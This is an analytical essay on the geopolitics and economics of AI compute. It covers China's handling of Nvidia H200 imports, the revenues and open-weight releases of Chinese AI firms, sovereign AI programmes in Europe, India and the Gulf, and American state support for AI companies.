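By January 2026, Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, far more than Nvidia had in stock. MPost's *China Clears Major Tech Firms To Buy Over 400K Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) reports that Chinese customs had blocked imports of the H200 and that officials had told companies to buy advanced chips only when necessary. Officials also discussed making companies buy a certain number of Chinese chips for every H200. At the end of January, while Nvidia's then chief executive Jensen Huang was visiting China, the government approved more than 400,000 H200s for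 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

Further reports of Chinese approval followed in March, and Nvidia restarted production, according to PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU*. By mid-May, however, Nvidia had not delivered any chips. The United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but they pulled back after new guidance from Beijing, according to a Reuters report in Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). One source said unspecified changes on the American side had partly caused the shift. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* adds that Beijing was reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China.

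In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s after all if they stated how many they needed and why. The total might be below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as temporary relief for companies short of training chips. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

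In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia then announced it had stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason.

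Nvidia's accounts give some reason to doubt the count of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to late October, which would be only $4,000 per chip, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia sold many of the chips in earlier quarters, or customers hadn't paid for them yet, or the count is too high. If the count is right, China was keeping out about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei expected to produce in all of 2026.

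Chinese companies seem to have obeyed the restrictions on imports, but they kept using Nvidia chips where they could. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job advertisements from six leading Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while looking into Chinese alternatives. Moonshot rents most of its computing power abroad. It planned to approach Chinese chipmakers about training only after the United States restricted such rentals in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Meituan, a food-delivery company, said it had trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, according to Fortune (2026). Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60% by the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, though American restrictions caused part of the fall.

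A government that cared only about national income might also have discouraged purchases. Washington has repeatedly stopped and restarted sales, so a careful buyer wouldn't want to depend on them. And young chipmakers may need customers now to become competitive later.

Neither reason fits 2026 very well. An H200 that has reached China keeps working even if the United States bans sales again, so fear of being cut off is a reason to stock up. The companies that faced this risk had ordered two million. Chinese chipmakers could already sell almost everything they made, so keeping the H200 out won them few extra sales, while it deprived Chinese laboratories of a lot of computing power. Better software for Chinese chips may still bring benefits in later years. But the more natural explanation is that Beijing accepted slower progress in AI to depend less on the United States. It gave up a better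 supplier because that supplier was American, as the political account predicts, though it relaxed the rules when the shortage of chips became severe.

### What Chinese AI companies earn

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a study of how Chinese AI companies make money. The six leading companies together earned about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The table gives the annualised figures that 张 reports from the study.

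| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

These figures are rough. Rhodium Group's estimate of DeepSeek's revenue is half as large. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models and leave out much of their other AI revenue.

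Chinese companies have many users, but those users pay little. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, similar to the roughly 5% of ChatGPT users who do. But prices are lower in China. A subscription to Zhipu's chatbot costs about 79 yuan ($12) a month, while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's gross margin on its apps was under 5%, compared with 69% on selling model access and services to businesses.

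ByteDance and Alibaba can afford to offer AI at low prices because it brings in money in their other businesses. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. ByteDance's video model makes it cheaper to produce the very short television dramas popular in China. Studios released about 128,000 of these in the first quarter, nearly all made with AI, and then bought advertising on ByteDance's video app to find viewers.

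Low revenue alone, without any effect from export controls, could explain why China has so much less compute than the United States. The six Chinese companies in the table earned about a tenth of the combined revenue of all eight companies. If compute were proportional to revenue, China would have about 10% of the two countries' total, and it has received about 12% since 2022.

But a shortage of chips also keeps revenue low by forcing companies to turn away paying customers. Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba all paused or limited new subscriptions between April and July 2026 because they didn't have enough computing power, according to Caixin Global.

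Companies also buy chips for the revenue they expect, so investment is a better guide than current sales. Rhodium Group estimates that Chinese companies are investing about $139 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres. At equal prices, that would buy China about 12% of the world's new compute, but it is getting less than 7%, or about 9% if the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong aren't already counted. Revenue can therefore explain why China's share is small, but not why China gets so few chips for its money. American controls probably account for most of that difference, and Beijing's own restrictions for some of it.

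Money could become a tighter limit in later years. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in the first half of 2025, but were 16 billion short in the same period a year later. American cloud companies can borrow more easily. However, private investors have valued Chinese laboratories highly, with DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic.

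### Why give the models away?

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. DeepSeek had published the weights of its V4 model in April. Both companies gave away models that were expensive to develop, and anyone who downloads the weights can sell access in competition with the developer.

Zhipu's GLM 5.3 Flash is an example of how a developer can lose business to other companies that sell access to its model. Zhipu published the model on 26 August 2026 and offered access at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A day later 12 other companies were selling access to it, and by mid-September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Zhipu. In 20 days Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22%, although total use grew by 17%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers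 spend on its models, according to the Epoch AI study.

A follower may still gain from publishing its model's weights because it has trouble attracting customers otherwise. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). On the platform of Vercel, an American software company, DeepSeek's share of use rose from 1% to 23% between April and June, but its share of spending stayed in the low single digits. Publishing the weights also helps when chips are scarce, since foreign companies can run the model on their own Nvidia hardware. Alibaba has another reason to publish because users of its open models often rent its cloud servers to run them.

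Moonshot also wants those foreign companies to pay it. Kimi K3's licence requires any business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. The company reportedly wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. The licence may be hard to enforce, partly because American copyright law might not protect weights produced by an automated process. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) notes that the strategy of publishing open models depends largely on future revenue.

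The national explanation is that open models give China influence abroad. Huang and Li report that until recently Beijing wanted Chinese models to spread quickly because it saw them as a form of soft power. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* notes that Kimi K3 came out around the time of a speech in which President Xi Jinping presented China as a benefactor of open-source AI. The government clearly liked the laboratories' open releases, but that doesn't mean the laboratories made them to serve its aims.

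ByteDance keeps its top models closed, and Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time shortly before DeepSeek published V4. If the government were directing the open releases, these big companies would probably be the first to take part. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* attributes Alibaba's decision to company strategy, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu went on publishing their best models. This pattern fits the commercial explanation, since ByteDance and Alibaba have more customers and data centres of their own than DeepSeek and Moonshot do, and so lose more by letting others sell their best models.

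### Official limits on open models

A better test would be a case where the companies and the government want different things, and one may be coming. In July 2026 officials discussed delaying some releases and restricting foreign access to models with sensitive technology, because they worried that adversaries might use the technology against China.

In October the government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of restricted and banned exports. Companies would need a licence to export the weights of any model that was trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten best in certain capabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters. The proposal would also ban exports of some AI tools for writing malicious code that could attack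 critical infrastructure or government systems.

But the draft makes an exception for open-source releases. The commerce ministry's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* ("Announcement No. 48 of the commerce and science ministries"; MOFCOM, 2026) exempts technology that is already public. A ministry spokesperson promised exporters automatic licences for new open-source releases, granted almost as soon as they applied. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence.

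The proposal was not yet final in early December, although companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies. Thorbecke writes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing isn't stopping open models now but is making clear that it can. Officials can easily grant licences automatically while they approve of open models, but they could stop doing so.

Since the proposal, Tencent and Moonshot have released models that are less capable of cyberattacks, and Alibaba has released its latest flagship model without its weights, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Alibaba's decision is weak evidence of government pressure, because it had already withheld the weights of its best model months earlier. The reduced cyber abilities are stronger evidence, though American companies have restricted similar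 abilities too. So far, commercial motives explain most decisions to publish or withhold weights, and the government has mainly allowed them. Political motives would clearly matter more if the government refused a licence for a model that Moonshot wanted to publish.

### More producers in the world

Chinese policy has mixed effects on competition at home. The government approved the first H200 chips for three of the country's largest companies, which may put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. State funds increase competition when they finance new companies, although many of those fail.

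State support that keeps Chinese producers in business reduces concentration worldwide. Even if Beijing favoured so few laboratories that only two or three survived, the world would have two or three more independent producers than if American companies served everyone. State support also reduces concentration in chips, where state investors have helped to build an alternative to Nvidia, though it is still much weaker.

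The laboratories could probably have started without much direct state funding, given the size of their market and the private money they have raised. They may need the state-backed chip industry more in future. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Someone familiar with its operations told Reuters that capacity in China couldn't replace that computing power.

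Open weights extend the effect to people who don't build models. Chinese laboratories provide nearly all of the world's up-to-date open models, according to Transpacifica.

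## National AI programmes in Europe, India and the Gulf

China wanted not to depend on foreigners, and it also had a huge protected market, rich internet companies and state money. Many other governments have the same aim but far fewer of these advantages, so their programmes help test whether national motives are enough to create a frontier developer.

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, counts government-backed projects that invest in AI infrastructure, models or data to reduce foreign dependence. By mid-2026 it covered 184 projects in 67 countries, up from one project in January 2023, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that the ten largest spenders account for about 90% of disclosed investment, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds.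 These sums combine money already spent with money only announced, so they reflect governments' ambitions better than the data centres they have running.

### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has a network of 19 "AI factories", computing centres for companies and researchers. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed much larger "gigafactories", which groups of companies and public bodies would build and run. An informal call drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. The formal call opened on 30 July 2026. It offers up to €10 billion of EU and national money for up to seven sites and should attract at least €20 billion from private investors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The Commission had earlier planned on €20 billion of public money, according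 to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování* ("The European dream of AI gigafactories is stuck in paperwork").

The table shows the most that the EU would pay for each site and the minimum number of chips reported by Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology network. National governments would match the EU's payments.

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum number of sites | 4 | 3 |
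| Minimum chips per site | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million |

The EU would pay a total of €1 billion for the seven sites in the first phase and €4 billion in the second. Only the first billion is available so far, and the rest depends on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*. The finished sites would hold at least 600,000 chips in total, about as many as the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski count in SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone. The first phase could bring fewer than half of the planned chips, because medium sites may start with about a third of theirs and large sites with half.

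No bids for the EU's AI gigafactories had arrived three weeks before the original deadline, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) ("Europe extends the deadline for AI gigafactories"). Bidders often wait until the end, so that alone means little. But EuroHPC JU (2026), the EU's supercomputing body, has since moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 so that governments can finish their budgets, while keeping the deadline for large sites at 3 December 2026. No site is likely to open before 2028.

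Some likely bidders doubt that the plan makes commercial sense. Applicants told reporters that very few companies want to rent computers to train their own models. The rules reserve half of each site's capacity for training, while industry experts put training at about 30% of demand. Public money would nominally cover a third of the cost, but it pays only for chips, not for buildings, staff or electricity. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but remains wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

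On the other hand, the Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building its proposed site near Prague and will open it even if its bid fails. Commercial investors are planning many other European data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, forecasts almost 21 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2031, based on the total of announced projects. All seven gigafactories together would need only about one gigawatt, at Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of 130 to 180 megawatts per 100,000 chips.

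Much of Europe's compute would exist for commercial reasons alone, but seven gigafactories on the EU's terms probably would not. EuroHPC and 18 member states plan to buy computing time from them in advance, which Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes as guaranteed demand. These purchases would pay for European-run sites and for more training capacity than customers seem to want. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists "strategic autonomy" among the aims, and spending public money where demand is weak fits that aim better than a profit motive. Yet the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, so the gigafactories would still depend on American chips.

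### Mistral and the market for independence

Europe's leading developer, Mistral AI, has relied much more on private investors. The Paris company, founded in 2023, raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that Samsung, a Korean company, led the round. Deutsche Telekom invested another €100 million in November and plans to help German companies and public bodies adopt Mistral's AI, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an französischem KI-Entwickler Mistral AI* (2026) ("Deutsche Telekom takes a stake in the French AI developer Mistral AI").

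Samsung has no obvious reason to care about European independence, so its investment suggests that Mistral is a plausible business. But independence is part of what Mistral sells. Its vice-president for science, Pierre Stock, argues that no company should depend on someone who can cut off its AI overnight, and offers open weights as the remedy. *Mistral AI publie les poids ouverts de son modèle « Large 4 »* ("Mistral AI publishes the open weights of its 'Large 4' model") reports that Stock applies the same argument to Chinese laboratories, which might stop publishing their weights. The American order of June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off two models made this argument more persuasive.

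A bank that pays for a supplier whose service nobody can switch off is making an ordinary commercial decision, but it is protecting itself against a risk that comes from governments. Mistral could probably have existed if no government had ever restricted AI, since investors were funding many AI laboratories in 2023. But it would have had less to offer customers who could buy a better American model.

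### India's mission and Sarvam

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at 100 billion rupees, or about $1.14 billion. The programme invests in national computing capacity and supports private companies that build AI for Indian languages, such as Sarvam AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 current chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, the Mission's whole budget would buy about 23,000 to 38,000 chips.

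India now has 11 projects in the CNAS index, more than any other country. It presented two models, Sarvam's and Param2, at an AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe models such as Sarvam's as tools for health and education. They think India defines sovereignty by usefulness at home rather than equality with the leaders. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, cites reports that the government could take a small stake in Sarvam in return for public support.

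AI in Indian languages has a commercial case because so many people speak them. But a company that only wanted to serve those customers could adapt a foreign open-weight model for a few million dollars. Paying for a domestic developer makes more sense if the government also wants control. Sarvam is a private company and might have survived without the Mission, though probably with less compute. The Mission would not exist without national motives, but it is small compared with the data centres investors have announced for India. Europe 2031 lists three such sites with a combined capacity of five gigawatts, which would cost roughly $200 billion at Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate of almost $40 billion per gigawatt.

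Singh and Sengupta use a formula to explain why India's control over models lags behind its strengths in data and computing. They measure control over models (M) on a scale from 0 to 1:

M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, with a maximum of 1

Here x is spending on models and a is how well the country turns money into capability. D and C are its strength in data and computing, also from 0 to 1, and θ is how much each increases the benefit of the other. Because the last term multiplies D by C, a country with good data gains little from it without computers. For example, if θ is 0.5 and D is 0.8, the last term is 0.08 when C is 0.2 and 0.32 when C is 0.8. Singh and Sengupta therefore recommend that India invest in data and computing together.

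The formula assumes that the first rupees spent on models bring the largest gains. This is reasonable for a translation service, which is useful long before it is perfect, but it describes frontier development poorly, because spending half the necessary money produces a model that competitors have already surpassed.

### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The Gulf has no frontier laboratory, but not for lack of money. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, about 130 times the budget of India's Mission. The UAE has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and agreed with the United States on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. If 100,000 chips need 130 to 180 megawatts, the finished campus could hold about three to four million chips, at least five times as many as Europe's gigafactories. Saudi Arabia's state-backed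 company HUMAIN is developing Arabic-language models and plans to spend more than $100 billion, with a target of 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

Most of this capacity is still planned. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud is already operating, with a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. The American company Oracle runs it so that sensitive government data stays inside the emirate, according to the CNAS index.

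The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for its partnership with Washington. This is fairly good evidence that political motives help explain where chips go. The country already had money and energy in January 2025, but the American diffusion framework left it out of the top tier. The large campus became possible once the American government agreed to it, and that agreement depended on the Emirates' relations with China.

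The Emirati government's own motives look more commercial than Europe's. A rich oil exporter can expect a return on data centres when chips are scarce, and a country that mainly wanted independence would be unlikely to have let a foreign government limit its other partnerships. The Emirati and Saudi campuses might well attract investors on commercial grounds, if the United States allowed the chip exports. The commercial case for Falcon is weaker, since anyone can download it for free, and a cloud that keeps government data in the country clearly serves a wish for control. State investors supply much of the money in both countries, so it is hard to know how low a return they would accept.

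### Who runs sovereign data centres?

A data centre on a country's own soil may be subject to a foreign government's authority. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. The researchers asked an AI search tool the same question about each of 193 countries, checked the results by hand and searched further where the tool found nothing. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total, and recorded the operator of each. The data end in the third quarter of 2024.

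| Operator | Share of all investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| American company | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company elsewhere | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these were larger than average. Among projects whose operator Richardson and colleagues could identify, American companies accounted for about 75% of the investment. American companies operated, supplied, owned or invested in projects that made up 93% of the investment in AI projects. Every AI project that disclosed its graphics chips used American designs.

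An operator's nationality matters because a government can give orders to its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% brings the share that American law might reach to 76%. This figure is rough because it uses investment to measure computing power and because Chinese projects are hard to find. Legal reach also doesn't guarantee control, since the host country can resist it.

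The more recent CNAS index finds a similar dependence. More than three-fifths of its infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. About half of the new projects since January 2026 have no disclosed foreign partner, which could mean that governments are becoming more independent or just that they are publishing less. CNAS concludes that a country which builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly moves its dependence to another layer of American technology.

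### What most states can control

Woodward and Rogoyski treat sovereignty as a set of separate abilities. They think most states can run models on computers they control, decide what data those models use, adapt open-weight models to their own needs and teach people to test the models. Almost no state can train new models at the leaders' pace.

| What a state might want to do | Approximate cost |
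|---|---|
| Run models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Control data and audit AI systems | Modest, mainly legal and institutional |
| Adapt an open-weight model | Under $10 million per model |
| Test models and train specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Train a frontier model in late 2027 | $1–3 billion per model |

The Emirates could pay for dozens of models of the kind in the last row. But training costs keep rising steeply, so a developer has to keep finding much larger sums. It also needs experienced researchers, and Woodward and Rogoyski think money alone cannot buy that experience. xAI caught up quickly by spending heavily, but it could hire from the other American laboratories and buy chips without a licence.

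A less capable model can still be worth having. Switzerland trained its own model, Apertus, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. It does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS, although it is well behind the frontier in general. Woodward and Rogoyski are less confident that an older model is enough to defend against cyberattacks, because attackers may have a newer one.

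Published weights are also of little use without suitable computers. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3, while a compressed version of Mistral Large 4 needs only four of Nvidia's latest chips. A small state could buy enough chips for either model, but it would still depend on an American supplier for replacements.

### Could middle powers share the cost?

Countries too small to pay alone could share the cost, as European countries did for the satellite navigation system Galileo. Woodward and Rogoyski see shared computing centres as a workable middle path and cite a supercomputer in India that uses American chips and Emirati financing. In November 2026, 59 European founders and scientists, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion, asked for a large AI allocation in the next EU budget. They argued that Europe cannot win "a heavyweight fight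 with featherweight budgets", according to IO+'s *LeCun, ElevenLabs, DeepL urge EU to put AI in the next budget* (2026). Some of them run companies that would benefit, but they are right that Europe has spent little. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, roughly what Mistral raised in one funding round.

Under the entry formula, countries could pool their spending to support an AI developer that none of them could support alone. If ten countries each spend 2 on AI models and a developer's fixed cost is 20, together they could support exactly one, but only if all of them buy from it. If their companies can choose a better American model, the joint developer won't cover its costs. The ten governments would then have to keep subsidising it or restrict its competitors, and their citizens would pay through taxes or get worse AI.

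Europe's current plan divides the money among as many as seven sites, which will rent computers to many users, and doesn't create a common developer. Sharing has also slowed the programme, because EuroHPC had to wait for national budgets. A single European laboratory with most of the programme's chips would have a better chance of reaching the frontier, but 18 governments would have to agree on where to put it and who should run it.

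### How close the followers have come

Mistral Large 4, whose weights Mistral published on 29 October 2026, is the best test of how far a developer can get without the scale of American or Chinese developers. It has a trillion parameters, and Mistral trained it from scratch in two months on about 4,000 Nvidia chips in its European data centres. Even if each chip matched four H100s, the total would be about 16,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1% of the compute that Anthropic was using for all purposes at the end of 2025.

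The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks Mistral Large 4 as the most intelligent model from outside the United States and China, according to Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* ("Mistral Large 4 reveals its weights"). On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, it scores 48%, level with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, it scores 41% to GLM-5.3's 40%. Mistral has therefore caught up with a leading Chinese developer of open models, at least in coding. But the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by a few months, so Mistral remains close behind the frontier.

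Models from government programmes are further behind. CNAS describes every national model trained from scratch as far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. One of the largest, South Korea's A.X K1, has 519 billion. The Korean government helped fund it, but SK Telecom, which led the project, bought the chips itself and used at most 1,536 of them.

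So far, a national motive without enough scale has not produced a frontier developer. It has given some developers below the frontier, including Mistral and Sarvam, customers or computing time that they might otherwise have lacked, though there is no proof that either would have failed without it. It has also moved some compute, most clearly to the Gulf, and could move much more. Europe 2031 estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, and that this share will be only slightly higher in 2031 under current policy but could reach 15% with a much more ambitious programme. Chip factories are already working close to their limit, so most of the extra chips would otherwise have gone to the United States.

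## American state support for AI companies and proposals to own them

European, Indian and Gulf governments spend public money on AI partly because investors alone would not build what those governments want. The American government has had less need to spend its own money. On 21 January 2025 President Trump announced Stargate, a data centre project, at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The companies planned to spend $500 billion over four years, none of it from the American government. Trump promised emergency measures to get the data centres electricity.

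### Permits, power and a stake in Intel

Most federal help since then has also been permission rather than money. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Under the plan, agencies were to approve data centres faster, open federal land to them and help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. Before funding AI projects in a state, agencies were also to consider whether its AI laws were too strict. The Energy Department picked four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for companies to build on.

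That November Trump ordered the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The mission links the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on problems such as nuclear fusion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia signed agreements to take part. They gain a prestigious partner, but the mission doesn't pay to train their frontier models.

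A permit can be worth far more to a company than it costs the government, because a data centre that opens a year late loses a year of sales. The hyperscalers gain most from quick permits, along with Nvidia and developers that build their own sites, such as OpenAI and SpaceX. Trump also wants data centres built in America. He said he was "not happy" about a large Google facility in Finland and warned that China wanted every data centre Americans turned down, according to News' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026). If he acted on this complaint, politics would influence where the chips go, since Google presumably chose Finland for its low costs.

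The government has spent more directly on chipmaking. In August 2025 it took a 9.9% stake in Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded the company. Intel makes few of the chips that train frontier models, and its factories had been losing billions of dollars a year. The grants were meant to bring chip production back from Asia, which private investors weren't offering to fund on the same scale. Political motives therefore help explain where some chip factories are, though so far this has had little effect on who can build a frontier model.

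The US government has announced 43 deals for shares, or for rights to buy them, since Trump's second term began, and has spent about $30 billion on these deals, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The table compares this spending with private money. Its figure for Anthropic, from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), includes the company's private sale of shares to other companies.

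| | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Federal share deals in all industries, January 2025 to autumn 2026 | about $30 billion | Government |
| Intel's part of that | $8.9 billion | Government |
| Anthropic's share sales, November 2026 | $107.3 billion | Investors |
| Hyperscalers' investment, 2026 | about $770 billion | The companies and their lenders |

All these federal deals, including those with mining companies and a firm that hopes to produce Venezuelan oil, total about 4% of what the hyperscalers are investing in a single year. That figure excludes tax relief. Since July 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the full cost of equipment such as AI chips in the year they buy it. This is probably worth more to a hyperscaler than any grant, but it is hard to call it AI policy because businesses in every industry can use it. Public money has not added a frontier developer in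 the United States, and the existing ones would probably remain if it were withdrawn.

### China as an argument for the companies

The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology companies, thinks talk of a race with China serves those companies' interests. If their growth is a matter of national security, the government has a reason to support them, critics who want regulation seem to be harming the country, and the companies may become too strategically important to be allowed to fail. AI Now traces this argument to the mid-2010s. Opponents of a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability all invoked the Chinese threat. More recently, OpenAI argued that national security required letting it train on copyrighted work, and threatened to move its business elsewhere if the government did not support it enough.

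If AI Now is right, much of the evidence for the political account supports the economic one instead, because the stated security motive would be a cover for profit.

One episode from 2026 closely fits AI Now's argument. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May setting up a 90-day government review of advanced models before release. Buntz (2026), in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*, reports that he called off the signing hours beforehand, after Musk, Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks phoned to say the review would slow American laboratories in their competition with China. Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies whose models the review would have delayed. The order Trump signed in June makes the review voluntary and limits it to 30 days.

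Their argument had some merit, since three months is a large part of an American lead over China that has averaged seven months. But a review before release delays sales more than research. A laboratory could keep training its next model during the review, and the government could presumably arrange early access for the military, so the delay would mainly have reduced the companies' revenue.

Export controls are much harder for AI Now to explain. AI Now concedes in its report that they closed a huge market and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". Nvidia responded by promoting sovereign AI, a term AI Now says the company coined, so that it could sell to governments as well as hyperscalers. AI developers did benefit from the controls on China, but Washington has also been willing to cost them money. Its June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models, and the White House reportedly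 asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few approved partners. If security were only a pretext, the government would not have held up products that two of the country's most valuable companies wanted to sell.

Other decisions have gone the opposite way, as when Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. This raised the company's income at the expense of the lead that the export controls were supposed to protect. Rivalry with China has therefore been both a convenient argument against regulation and a real reason for restrictions. Which of these prevails seems to depend on the year and on who influences the president.

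By the autumn of 2026 the leading laboratories were asking for regulation. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), Amodei proposed on 30 November that Congress consider requiring independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The administration had no plans for such measures. Trump had said in September that the Justice Department and the FBI were sufficient guardrails and that regulation could put companies out of business.

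Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed cost of compliance, while makers of small custom models cannot. In the entry formula, regulation would raise F and leave room for fewer firms. This worry is reasonable for small developers, if the rules applied to them, but less convincing at the frontier, where a newcomer that can afford the chips can also afford auditors. The leaders would lose the most from the pause, because they have the best models to use in developing the next ones.

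### Aschenbrenner's government project

If security is a real motive, governments should want more control over AI as it becomes more capable. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027 and then speed up its own development, soon giving whoever led a decisive military advantage. He argued that a start-up could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies and that no government would leave it under a start-up's control.

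The essays suggest that leading laboratories such as OpenAI might merge more or less voluntarily into a national effort, rather than being seized by the military. The cloud companies would supply the compute. The laboratories' relationship with the government could resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's with the Pentagon. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and work under the government's direction.

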